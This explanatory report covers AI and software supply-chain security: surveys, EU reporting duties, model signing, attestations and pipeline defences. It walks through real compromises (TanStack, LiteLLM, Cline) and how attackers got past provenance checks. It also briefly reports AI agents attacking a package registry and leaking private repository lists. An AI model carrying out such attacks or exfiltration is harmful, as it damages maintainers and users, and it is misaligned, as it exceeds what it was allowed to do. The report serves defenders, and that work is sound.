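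Orca Security's *State of AI Security Report* (2026) gives more detail about its sample, the production environments of more than 1,200 organizations that used Orca's platform in the second quarter of 2026. It found that 29.5% of organizations using AI had left at least one AI key in an insecure place. Among those using Anthropic's software library, the share rose from 13% in Orca's 2024 report to 40%, while among Hugging Face users it fell from 35% to 24.9%.

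Some of Orca's other figures need more careful reading. It reports that 81% of organizations with AI packages have at least one with a known flaw. But it counts numpy, a general mathematics library, and Pillow, an image library, as AI packages, and many programs without any AI use them. It also reports that 99.9% of its customers' alerts with an available fix remain unpatched. If an alert disappears once the customer installs the fix, this figure would leave out most repairs.

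Orca reports that 80% of organizations using SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running models, have all five insecure default settings switched on. This headline figure can't be right, because Orca's separate figures for the five settings range from 47.9% to 78.3%. An organization with all five must have the least common one, so the true share is at most 47.9%.

### Do poorly governed companies have more incidents?

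Red Hat found that 97% of organizations had at least one cloud-native security incident in the previous year. That leaves about 18 of the 600 respondents without one, too few to compare with the rest. Red Hat also counts detecting a known flaw in running software or failing an audit as an incident, so a company with good scanners and frequent audits could report more incidents than one that never checks.

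Surveys report lower figures when they ask narrower questions. In the Cloudsmith survey, 44% had experienced a security incident caused by a third-party dependency. Docker's *Securing the Software Supply Chain in the Age of AI*, based on a survey of 400 professionals in North America by the research firm Omdia, reports that 77% of organizations had a software supply-chain incident within 12 months. In the same survey, 40% ranked AI as the greatest risk to their software supply chain. Yet the most common attacks, which Docker's *The Software Supply Chain Is Under Siege* puts at 38%, exploited known flaws in third-party software, a problem companies had long before they used AI.

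Red Hat says that organizations with a well-defined strategy are more likely to use supply-chain security tools, and that 61% of them are very confident they can secure their supply chain. It does not report whether they had fewer incidents, and confidence is a poor substitute for incident data because it depends on whom you ask. Williams (2026) reports in *Manifest flags AI readiness gap between execs & AppSec* that 80% of executives thought their organizations were prepared for AI-related supply-chain threats, but only 40% of application security practitioners agreed.

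IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which Orca cites, comes closest to measuring harm. Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $670,000 more than other breaches, and 20% of the breached organizations attributed at least part of the breach to shadow AI. But the comparison includes only companies that had a breach, so it can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. Large companies may also have more unapproved tools and more expensive breaches for unrelated reasons.

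UpGuard, which sells software for finding unapproved suppliers, says that suppliers that employees bring in without a security review are three times as likely as reviewed suppliers to have a "poor" security score. The comparison uses security scores rather than incidents, and a small startup that employees discover might score badly anyway.

These surveys therefore show that weak governance and security incidents are both common, but not that one leads to the other. Incidents could also affect governance, since companies often write a policy because of a bad incident. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow the same companies for several years and count incidents by one definition before and after each company introduced a control.

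Incident reports give better evidence of cause than surveys because they trace the steps of an attack. Unrevoked credentials, for example, led to both the October attack on LiteLLM and the malicious Cline release. But nobody knows how many companies with equally poor habits have never been attacked.

### Governance as a control

To manage its classifier and its agent, the ticket team would first need an inventory of its AI components, much of which a bill of materials can hold. A spreadsheet filled in by staff would miss whatever they forgot. The team could instead build most of the list from dependency files, workflow files and cloud accounts. The scans by Orca and Tenable suggest that software can find a good deal this way. Such scans would still tend to miss a model that a program downloads only after it starts, so the team should also record what its running programs fetch.

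Each entry needs an owner, preferably a team, because individual engineers leave. The owner must have the authority to switch the component off and must answer reports from outsiders. Cline left such reports unanswered for weeks.

The next requirement is an approval route that is quicker than going around it, because a developer who needs a model the same day will not wait three weeks for a committee. Participants at the 2025 meeting recommended "paved paths", ready-made workflows that already meet the company's rules, because developers are more likely to adopt security practices that fit their existing work. For the ticket team, this could be an internal store of approved models that programs can load as easily as models from Hugging Face. A developer would need a review only for a model that isn't in the store.

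The practitioners suggested letting only experienced developers use agents for high-impact actions, such as changing code, while junior engineers could use them for read-only tasks. They also worried that many junior engineers rely on AI tools without understanding networks or build systems. The rule would leave high-impact actions to people more likely to notice when an agent does something strange, though experienced developers get misled too.

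Companies also need to limit the data they send to outside services. Participants at the meeting mostly relied on agreements that the provider will not retain the data, along with isolated environments and ongoing legal reviews. The ticket team could remove names and card numbers before its routing library sends a difficult ticket to a language-model service. An agreement with the provider would not cover copies in the team's own systems, such as a gateway's logs. In LiteLLM's case, such logs may have exposed a maintainer's token.

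Finally, organizations have to remove AI components they no longer use. Tenable found that 73% of the roles for SageMaker and 70% of those for agents on Bedrock, another Amazon AI service, were inactive. An attacker who gets into the account could use the permissions these roles still have. A retirement rule would set a review date for each component and require its owner to delete the model, credentials, roles and stored data when retiring it.

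Retiring a model can be expensive when other systems depend on it. Orca found that 29.1% of organizations using AI cloud services still had text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI embedding model, more than two years after OpenAI released better and cheaper replacements. To switch, a company has to reprocess its whole document collection, so many put it off. A company that knows the cost in advance can schedule the work before the provider's shutdown date forces it.

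None of these studies tested any of the five practices against a comparison group. The best evidence that effort helps comes from Orca's two reports. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of organizations using SageMaker whose notebooks allowed full administrator access fell from 98% to 75.8%. The share that had not configured a safer way for machines to obtain cloud credentials fell from 77% to 47.9%. Orca attributes these improvements to deliberate repairs, although a different mix of customers could also have lowered the shares.

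Safer default settings don't always remove a risk. Amazon now adds random characters to the default names of SageMaker's storage buckets because attackers could guess the old names. Orca still found that the share of SageMaker organizations with at least one guessable name rose from 45% to 86% (elsewhere it gives 92.9%). The change doesn't rename existing buckets, and Orca says some organizations still use the old naming pattern for new ones.

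### The EU's reporting deadlines

Most of these practices are voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now sets deadlines that are hard to meet without some of them. The act covers products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. According to its recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the duty to report certain security events has applied since September 11, 2026, and the whole regulation applies from December 11, 2027.

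A manufacturer must report severe incidents affecting a product's security and actively exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the product that reliable evidence shows someone is exploiting without permission. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on these duties, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either one and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

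Cloudsmith's announcement lists a detailed assessment as due 48 hours after a company becomes aware of a breach, but the law allows 72 hours.

Under guidance that the Commission published on July 27, 2026, the clock starts when the manufacturer, after a prompt initial assessment, is reasonably certain that the event has happened (Mondaq, *Ready, respond, report*). The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the authorities to consult it when they interpret the rules.

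An incident is severe if, for example, it could lead to malicious code running in the product or on users' systems. Mondaq gives the example of an attacker who compromises the channel a manufacturer uses to release security updates. An attack on a commercial product like the one on LiteLLM in October would therefore qualify. An unexploited flaw would not, however serious it was, so the ticket team would have no duty to report a scanner's warning that its model file could run code.

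Companies file their reports through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the first version accepts reports only through a web form, and that a manufacturer who picks the wrong national response team may have to file again. The early warning requires little information. The manufacturer has to name the EU countries where it knows the product is available and, for a severe incident, indicate whether someone is suspected of causing it deliberately. Keeping these early requirements small is sensible, because the first accounts of the 2026 attacks were often wrong.

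Manufacturers must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. The reporting duties cover products that were already on the market.

Whether the ticket team has these duties depends on how customers get its program. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that software people use only through a browser is not itself covered. The program would be covered if the company supplied it as a container image for customers to run, however small the company was. A remote service counts as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the service and the product can't perform one of its functions without it. The outside language-model services that the routing library calls probably don't meet this definition,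 since other companies run them.

The downloaded model would be part of the product, no matter who made it. If someone hijacked the uploader's account and the next version of the model ran malicious code on customers' machines, the ticket company, not the uploader, would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours. To do so, it would need to know which releases contained the model and where it had sold them, but the team's script doesn't even record the model's version.

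Many companies would struggle to find such information quickly. In Cloudsmith's survey, 53% of respondents said they would need significant manual effort or time to produce a full report on their artifacts' versions and origins for a surprise audit. JFrog found that 48% of organizations need a week or more to gather evidence for a compliance audit. An audit requires more than an early warning does, but a company that takes a week to find out what it shipped will also miss the 72-hour deadline.

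National authorities can impose fines, but they cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline. They also cannot fine open-source software stewards, the organizations that support open-source projects, for any breach of the act. The act does not cover free and open-source software that nobody makes money from, so the stranger who uploaded the ticket team's model may have no duties under it.

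From December 2027, manufacturers will have to show that their products meet the act's security requirements. They can still use components without the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU rules. According to Sorena, a website that summarizes the Commission's answers to common questions, the manufacturer must exercise due diligence so that such a component doesn't compromise the finished product. The amount of testing depends on the component's role and risk. For a model that can misroute a security flaw report, a team should expect to do more than check the file's hash.

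### NIST's voluntary guidance

The US guidance on this subject is not binding by itself. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) adds AI-specific tasks to the agency's general framework for developing secure software. It is meant for companies that make models, companies that build models into products, and organizations that acquire those products.

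A company should verify the integrity, origin and security of a third-party model before using it, and scan and test it for flaws and malicious content. The same applies to datasets and adapter weights. NIST recommends these checks before release, whereas the EU's current duties begin after something has gone wrong.

The ticket team could pin the model by hash in a few minutes, which would cover much of the integrity check. Scanning the file would be almost as quick, though less reliable. Verifying the origin could be impossible without the uploader's help. If the team couldn't verify the origin, it would have to decide whether to use the model anyway.

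## Provenance: signatures, attestations and AI bills of materials

The ticket team could verify its model's origin if the uploader had published a trustworthy record of where the model came from and how they made it. Such a record is called provenance, and three kinds of tool help create one. A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. A build attestation also shows which system produced the file and from which source. An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software that went into the file.

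### Signing a model

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and that the file still has the same hash. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) points out that this check works wherever the file came from, including a mirror or a company's internal store. Pinning a model by hash also reveals changes, but the pin rejects the publisher's own updates until someone looks up the new hash. A signature lets a team recognize an update from the same publisher.

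Attackers can steal long-lived signing keys like any other credential. Sigstore can work without such keys. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore identifies the signer through an existing login and records the identity and signature in a public log. When a pipeline signs, its short-lived certificate names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag.

A model is usually a folder of files, so signing it requires a tool that covers all of them. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced such a tool in April 2025 from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The tool handles models of any format or size and can sign with Sigstore, certificates or ordinary keys. The matching specification, OpenSSF Model Signing, followed in June. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the software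 writes a manifest that lists the path and hash of every file in the model, and the publisher signs the manifest.

Signing only a model's weights would leave its other files open to tampering. A classifier's settings file maps each output number to a department, so an attacker who switched two entries could misroute tickets without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that depends on tampering with such files, including the templates that a program wraps around a model's input. People often change these small files after signing. Signing the whole release and checking it whenever the model runs would block the attack, but the paper describes this practice as rare on open model hubs.

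The uploader's signature also doesn't cover anything the ticket team makes from the model. The nightly job produces new weights, so the team would have to sign those itself.

A team also has to decide whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign a malicious model under another identity. One approach is to record who signed the first release and compare later signers with that record. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested this on packages from public registries. Of 165 packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases, 125 (75.8%) triggered an alert at some point, mostly because the certificate names a branch or tag and many projects use a new tag for each release. Ignoring the branch and tag cut the share to 13.9%, so a practical rule is to require the same repository and workflow file but accept any tag.

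### Attesting a build

A build attestation is a signed statement that links a file's hash to a claim about how the file was built. The in-toto project defines a general format for such statements. SLSA specifies what a claim about a build should contain and how well the build system should be protected. Sigstore often supplies the signature. On PyPI, an attestation can link a package file to the source repository, workflow and commit that produced it, according to PyPI (2024).

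SLSA's Build Levels 2 and 3 matter most here. At Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and signs a record of it. Level 3 adds isolation, so that builds can't influence one another and a build's steps can't access the credentials used to sign its record.

The ticket team's nightly training job is also a kind of build. Its attestation could list the hashes of the training script, the base model, that night's tickets and the new adapter weights. The team would then know which version of the base model each adapter belongs to. They could also use the hash of the tickets to confirm that a saved copy of the training set was the right one, but not to recover a set that the next night's job had overwritten.

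Outsiders can rarely repeat a training run to check its attestation, so the team has to trust the system that recorded the run. Some researchers have tried to make that system harder to fool. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes AIBoMGen, which writes and signs a bill of materials during training, and Atlas, which collects its records using protected areas of the processor and a public log.

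### Listing what is inside

CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for bills of materials, were created for ordinary software and have started to add fields for AI. A CycloneDX file can describe a model as a component with a name, version, license and links, plus a section on its training data and known limitations.

Such a list is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the university in the earlier example announces that its dataset contains poisoned examples. If the ticket team has a complete bill of materials for each release, it can search for the dataset's name and find the affected releases in minutes. It could also tell the EU authorities which versions of its product contained the model. But if the parent or data of one model in the chain isn't recorded, the team can't trace that model's origins any further.

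A bill of materials is only as reliable as whoever supplied its information. Tools that generate one for a Hugging Face model copy what the uploader entered on the model's page, and an uploader who poisoned a model is unlikely to disclose it.

### Four attacks on one model

Suppose the team's pipeline checks all three records before it deploys a new base model. The table gives the likely result for four attacks.

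| What happens | Signature | Build attestation | AI bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the file after release | Caught | Caught | Caught if it lists the file's hash |
| A thief uploads a new version with the uploader's stolen token | Caught, unless the thief can also sign as the uploader | Caught, if the team refuses versions without one | Missed |
| An attacker compromises the build system | Missed | Usually missed | Missed |
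| Someone poisons the training data before signing | Missed | Missed, though it may identify the dataset | Missed, but may help to find affected models later |

The stolen-token row depends on whether the team rejects unsigned models. If it accepts them because so many models are unsigned, the thief can leave the signature out. Automatic signing can also weaken the protection. According to OpenSSF, its partners have built a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models automatically during upload. This makes signing easy for honest authors, but if a hub signs whatever an account uploads, someone who has taken over the account also gets a valid signature.

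A poisoned model passes all three checks because its records are true.

These checks also need a fixed place to run, and the team has none while its program downloads the model from Hugging Face at startup. Container registries can store files other than images, so the team could check the model once, package it as an artifact and copy it to its own registry. Deployment files could then name the model by digest, and the team could apply the same access rules and signing tools it uses for images. Recent versions of Kubernetes can also mount the artifact in a container as a read-only folder, so the team does not need to build a huge image containing the weights.

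### How many packages and models have these records

Package registries have made attestations fairly easy through trusted publishing. A project registers its release workflow with the registry, which then accepts uploads the workflow makes with a short-lived token, so the project doesn't need a permanent password or key. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 20% of the files uploaded in 2025 came through trusted publishing and 17% of uploads included an attestation. The two figures are close because, as Sigstore explains, projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub action produce attestations by default.

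On Hugging Face, the uploader has to write the important parts of the record by hand, and most leave them out.

| Where | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| npm, popular packages (Santos-Grueiro) | Packages with signed build provenance | 51.4% |
| npm, randomly chosen packages (Santos-Grueiro) | Packages with signed build provenance | 25.9% |
| PyPI, 2025 (PyPI) | Uploads with an attestation | 17% |
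| Hugging Face, models with over 100 downloads (Erfan and colleagues) | Models that name a dataset | 39.4% |

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 Hugging Face models, including rarely used ones. Only 7.1% had declared training datasets, and 29.6% had a named base model. The gap between 7.1% and 39.4% probably comes mostly from the download threshold, since publishers of widely used models tend to document them better.

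The npm percentages are too high for the registry as a whole, because Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. The PyPI figure also depends on whether packages or uploads are counted. About 40% of the PyPI packages in the same study had an attestation on at least one release, compared with 17% of all uploads.

Erfan and colleagues ran an AI bill of materials generator from OWASP, a software security foundation, on 97,940 Hugging Face models. Completeness scores averaged 54.3 out of 100, and the lowest was 46.6. These scores overstate how complete the records are, because the generator awards 20 points for fields it can always fill in, such as the name of the file format and a serial number. The score for AI-specific documentation, which includes datasets and limitations, averaged 19.5%. Nearly every record had a description, but only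 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.22%) contained anything beyond placeholder text.

The generator may have caused some of the gaps. The fields for intended use and training information were empty in every record, although many model pages discuss intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method could affect which fields appear.

The ticket team has a slightly better than average chance of finding a named dataset, since 720 of the 1,266 text-classification models in the study (57%) listed one. Among models that cite a research paper, 65% listed a dataset, compared with 35% of the others. But the uploader types in the dataset's name, which doesn't prove which version of the data they used, or that they used it at all.

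None of these studies counted signed models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. NVIDIA is one careful publisher, so its practice is little evidence of how often unknown publishers on Hugging Face sign their models. Companies seem to be further along with their own container images, and 49% told Red Hat that they sign and verify them.

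### Cline's missing attestation

Attestations help only if someone checks them. Cline's case shows why that can be hard even when a bad release has none.

The malicious version 2.3.0 of Cline had no attestation. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) compares its npm record with that of a nightly test version from the same day. GitHub Actions had published the nightly version through trusted publishing, with an attestation, while the malicious version came from an ordinary npm account. The missing attestation could have warned users if earlier releases had one, but sources disagree about whether they did.

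Cline's own statements suggest that some earlier legitimate releases did not come through trusted publishing, although Likhith (2026) writes in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that all of them did. Rizwan writes that versions from 2.4.0 on "now include" attestations, which implies that earlier stable versions didn't. Six days before the attack, in a message that Khan published, Cline had said that authorized accounts of its organization had published all its npm versions, which would be an odd way to describe releases from GitHub Actions.

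The nightly version doesn't settle the question. Its version number is timestamped 12:17 UTC, 51 minutes after the malicious release, so it can't show what users had seen before the release. But the nightly was probably a routine automated run using an existing setup, since Cline didn't publish its corrected version until 19:23 UTC. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, also flagged the malicious version at 11:40 UTC and lists the departure from trusted publishing among its reasons. Most likely, Cline had recently moved its nightly versions to trusted publishing, perhaps after it learned of the flaw on February 9, and at least some stable versions still had no attestation.

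This matters because the JavaScript package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. Since late 2025, the rule has ignored test versions when checking a stable release. It would therefore have blocked Cline's version 2.3.0 if the previous stable releases had attestations, but not if only the nightly versions did.

Cline had also left publishing by token switched on. Plate notes that npm recommends restricting it once a project has set up trusted publishing. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish a total of 41 malicious releases. Refusing uploads by token would have stopped the 20 releases for which the attacker had only a token, but not the other 21, because there the attacker controlled a maintainer's whole account.

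### How often a missing attestation gives an attack away

Santos-Grueiro also ran pnpm's rule on the 41 releases, and it flagged 17, including both malicious versions of axios. The rule couldn't have flagged the March attack on LiteLLM, because the project's earlier releases had no attestations either.

LiteLLM had no earlier evidence of origin, which is usual for compromised packages. Of 1,654 npm packages that attackers had compromised since April 2023, only 289 (17.5%) had such evidence. A few large campaigns account for many of these packages, so the share is uncertain, with a plausible range of 6.5% to 43.9%. The share should rise as more projects adopt attestations.

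Santos-Grueiro estimates that attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule with the access they already had. The rule checks whether a release has an attestation but not which repository the attestation names, so in most of these cases an attestation from the attacker's own repository would have been enough.

The rule also blocks legitimate releases. It prevented pnpm from installing the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, and a single release caused 14 of those failures. That release was a security fix for an old version of semver, a library for comparing version numbers, which a maintainer had published by hand. The rule cannot distinguish a maintainer's manual release from an attacker's. Many teams will make an exception for the fix. Excluding only that version leaves the rest of the package protected, but a team that excluded all of axios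 to admit a legitimate release that pnpm had blocked would also have let in the attacker's next one. In public repositories, 290 had excluded whole packages.

### Malicious releases with valid provenance

In 2026 attackers also published malware with valid attestations. On May 11 they compromised TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Unit 42 says a wave of attacks that month was the first to put malicious packages with valid SLSA provenance on npm. It attributes the wave to TeamPCP, the group behind the Trivy attack.

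The method resembled the one Khan had described for Cline, but without an AI agent. SLSA (2026) explains that one of TanStack's workflows used the trigger that gives outsiders' pull requests the project's own permissions. The attacker's pull request ran code that planted altered files in the build cache, and the release workflow later loaded them. That workflow could request a short-lived identity token, which the malicious code read from the runner's memory and used to publish to npm and sign the attestations. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. The malware then infected more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

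A team that checked for the expected repository and workflow would have accepted these packages. Trusted publishing had removed the long-lived token, but the attacker only needed a token that worked for a few minutes.

Some reports said that the malicious packages had valid Build Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project disagrees, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. It argues that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the altered cache and kept the signing identity out of the attacker's reach. The argument is convincing for this attack, though it comes from the framework's own project and nobody has tested it. GitHub users can currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that someone else wrote, so they have to trust whoever controls it. The project also suggests a simpler measure, an alert for any package published during a failed workflow run. Both runs that published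 the malware ended in failure, so this alert could have caught the attack within minutes.

Build isolation wouldn't have protected AsyncAPI, another open-source project. White Cloud Security's *AsyncAPI CI/CD Compromise* reports that in July attackers got their code into the project's repository, and the project's normal pipeline then built, signed and published it. A possible defense is SLSA's newer source track, which records how each commit entered the repository, including whether it met the review requirements. This would only work if users refused packages without such a record, and few projects publish one yet.

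LiteLLM's October release, which came from a repository with a lookalike name, is a less clear case. If it had an attestation naming that repository, a check for the official repository's exact name would have rejected the release.

Attacks through a project's own trusted publishing are still a small minority. Santos-Grueiro found that 119 of the 4,229 malicious versions in the npm census, about 3%, were published this way, across 46 packages. TanStack's packages may account for most of them. The share is low partly because most compromised packages had no attestations, so their attackers had no reason to use the project's pipeline.

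### A proposed gate for models

*Attesting LLM Pipelines*, by three researchers at the University of Glasgow, proposes combining these records in one check that a model must pass before a company trains, fine-tunes or deploys with it. The publisher would make two sets of claims. Training claims, written as in-toto attestations and signed through Sigstore, would cover the datasets and their hashes, the training code, the software environment, the main settings and the hardware. Release claims, recorded in a CycloneDX file, would cover the file format, any custom code in the model, scan results and the permissions the model needs.

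The gate first checks the model's format and rejects unsafe loading methods. It then verifies any signatures and attestations, scans the files, and decides whether to allow, quarantine or block the model, recording the reasons each time. It can also use findings from any tools the company already has for monitoring running programs.

In the paper's worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and requires a safer format or proof of origin. If the model starts unexpected programs or contacts outside servers during a trial run in an isolated environment, the gate blocks it. The ticket team's model would probably be quarantined too, since it is unsigned and comes from an unknown publisher. An engineer would then have to convert the file or approve it anyway.

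That quarantine step is the main practical problem. Because so few Hugging Face models have even a dataset listed, a strict gate would stop nearly all of them, and somebody would have to review each one. A lenient gate would let most models through with little evidence. The paper, published in 2026, doesn't say where a company should draw the line and reports no empirical results. The planned evaluation will measure the extra time, the number of exceptions and the false alarms on harmless models.

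The researchers' planned coverage measure counts an attack step as covered if at least one of the gate's rules reacts to it, so a gate that quarantined every model would get a perfect score. The score will be meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate. For backdoored models, the researchers plan to test whether the gate quarantines files with too little evidence of origin. A backdoored model with complete and honest records could still pass, so they suggest also testing the behavior of such models.

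## Automation: enforced checks in the pipeline and at deployment

The Glasgow researchers' gate is still a proposal, but the ticket team could turn on several simpler checks within a week. Attacks like the one on LiteLLM in March depend on a sequence of steps, and automated checks can interrupt that sequence at several points. The checks run every time, whether or not anyone remembers the rule.

### Pinning by content hash

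When a file is pinned by hash, the pipeline computes the file's hash after downloading it and stops if the hash differs from the recorded one. When TeamPCP moved Trivy's version tags, pipelines that pinned the action by commit hash kept running the old code.

An exact version number gives less protection, because a package release can contain several files and its owner may be able to add more later. Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days. PyPI advises developers to use lock files, which record the version and a hash for every package. LangWatch's *A note on the LiteLLM vulnerability* provides some evidence that this works. The company's products use LiteLLM to run workflows, and it reports that its lock files kept the malicious versions out.

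Pinning also protects code that a team has already reviewed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration from January 2026 in which a reusable instruction file for an agent came with a script that named a package without a version. At review, the package was harmless or did not exist yet. The script's author could later publish a malicious version, and the next run would install it even though the reviewed files had not changed. Pinning the package would have prevented this with little effort.

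Pinning a component also blocks fixes. LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in the database query that checks users' keys, according to LiteLLM (2026). A team that escaped the March attack by pinning the release just before it, and then didn't update the pin, would still have had that flaw.

Most teams therefore need software that proposes updates to their pins, such as GitHub's Dependabot. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt security releases. The median was 110.6 days without Dependabot and 10.4 days with Dependabot set to propose every new version. Projects that configure Dependabot are probably better maintained anyway, so Dependabot may not account for the whole difference.

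### Waiting periods for new releases

An update bot can also propose a malicious release within hours of its publication. A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes the bot or the package manager ignore any release younger than a set age, in the hope that somebody will find the malware first. Several people have checked how many past attacks a cooldown would have stopped. The table includes William Woodruff's count, taken from Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), and the review in GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*.

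| Who counted | What they counted | Length of wait | Kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos-Grueiro | 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks with stolen credentials | One day | 36 |
| Santos-Grueiro | The same | Seven days | 40 |
| Woodruff, in Nesbitt | 10 supply-chain attacks | Seven days | 8 |
| GitHub | 21 widely reported incidents | Three days | "The majority" |

The malicious releases Santos-Grueiro studied stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and every one with a known removal time was gone within two and a half days. A three-day wait, which is now Dependabot's default, would therefore have kept out the same 40 releases as a seven-day wait. A one-day wait would have kept out Cline's malicious release and both of LiteLLM's.

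These counts make a waiting period look more effective than it is, because they include only attacks that somebody found and wrote about. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against malware that lies dormant. Waiting also doesn't help much when someone registered an invented package name months ago.

Waits can also fail with GitHub actions. According to Nesbitt, Dependabot judges an action's age by the date of the commit behind its tag, so an old commit released yesterday passes a seven-day wait. Elastic, a security and search company, points out that attackers can also backdate commits. In *Dependency cooldowns*, Schneider distinguishes the Trivy attack from those on axios and LiteLLM because the Trivy attackers moved existing tags. Pinning by hash is the better defense in that case.

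If everyone waited to install new packages, fewer users would stumble on malware by accident, as McMahon did with LiteLLM. The telnyx case partly eases this concern, because PyPI automatically quarantined the package after reports from a pool of trusted researchers. Security companies also have reasons to inspect new packages even if nobody else installs them, but we don't know whether they would catch malware as quickly without any victims.

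The main drawback of the wait is that it can delay security fixes. Dependabot exempts security updates, but it recognizes them only after someone publishes an advisory about the flaw. A fix released before its advisory would wait the full three days. That seems acceptable next to a median of 10.4 days even among projects with frequent updates, but the risk may be growing. LiteLLM argues that attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a public fix into a working attack, and it plans to send fixes for its most serious flaws to customers privately first.

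Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had set a waiting period by the end of April 2026, before it became the default. Nearly two thirds of the settings were for seven days. No repository removed the waiting period entirely, which suggests that its drawbacks are tolerable for those who try it. A few exempted cryptographic libraries so that fixes would arrive at once.

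Configuration mistakes are easy to miss. Tanaka and colleagues excluded one repository because its maintainers had got the setting's name wrong, so its four-day wait had no effect. The package manager pnpm now waits one day by default, but unless the user sets a period explicitly, it will still install a newer release if no older one fits the request. The ticket team should set the wait in its package manager as well as in Dependabot, because developers and coding agents install packages without using Dependabot.

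### Credentials that expire

Pinning and waiting reduce the chance that malicious code will run in a pipeline. If it does run, short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with any it steals. A trusted-publishing token, for example, expires within minutes, so a thief can't store it for later.

Stored tokens gave the attacker plenty of time at Cline, and Elastic writes that tokens stolen from Trivy still worked weeks later.

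Expiring credentials don't stop an attacker who is already inside the release job, as the TanStack attack showed. PyPI recommends requiring a maintainer to approve each release before the job can publish. At TanStack, the malicious release would then have needed approval, though a maintainer might well have approved it because it looked routine.

An approval also protects a release only if the pipeline can reliably verify who gave it. The attacker in LiteLLM's October compromise approved the malicious release with a second maintainer's stolen token. A physical security key that the maintainer has to touch for every release would be harder to steal remotely.

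Setting this up takes some work, and PyPI supports trusted publishing from only four platforms. LiteLLM had been publishing from CircleCI, which is not one of them, and moved publishing to GitHub Actions after March. The ticket team doesn't publish packages, but its pipeline holds a password for the image registry. Many registries and cloud providers accept the same kind of short-lived token, so the team could delete that password.

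### Less access for build jobs and agents

Least privilege means giving each job only the permissions and secrets it needs. In September 2025, attackers used stolen developer accounts to add malicious workflow files to other people's projects. Elastic reports that they took 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories, about four from each. With least privilege, a project that stored one secret instead of four, and restricted it to one protected job, would have had less to lose.

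An easy first restriction on agents is to keep the repository token off the runner. Isbarov and colleagues found no drawbacks to this in their live tests.

Restricting the network interrupts the next step, when malware sends out the data it has found. The team lists the servers a job may contact, and the runner blocks everything else. According to BoostSecurity, the March malware sent stolen data to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Someone skimming a log could easily miss that address, but a runner that allows only exact names from the list would block it.

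Data can still leave through a permitted server. Nearly every job has to reach GitHub, and in the live tests Cline's agent leaked a list of private repositories by posting it there. Restrictions are also a nuisance to maintain, because a build can break when a package moves to a new download server. The ticket team's nightly training job is a good place to start, since it needs only the ticket database, the base model and the company's registry.

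Limits on outgoing traffic also protect other people from a company's own agents. Willison describes a September 2026 report by Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, in May.

There don't seem to be counts of how many attacks network limits would have stopped, although such counts exist for waiting periods. The argument for network limits depends on following known attacks step by step.

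### An admission rule for the ticket classifier

Pipeline checks do not catch deployments that bypass the pipeline. Admission control also checks those deployments, because Kubernetes applies it to every request to start or change something in the cluster, whoever sent it. Kubernetes runs this check after confirming the sender's identity and permissions, and before accepting the request.

A rule for the ticket classifier could read as follows:

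> The classifier may start only if the request names the program's image and the model by digest and both are in the company's own registry. Each must have an attestation signed by the team's release or training workflow. The model's attestation must name an approved base model and record a pass on the routing test. If the check cannot run, the request is refused.

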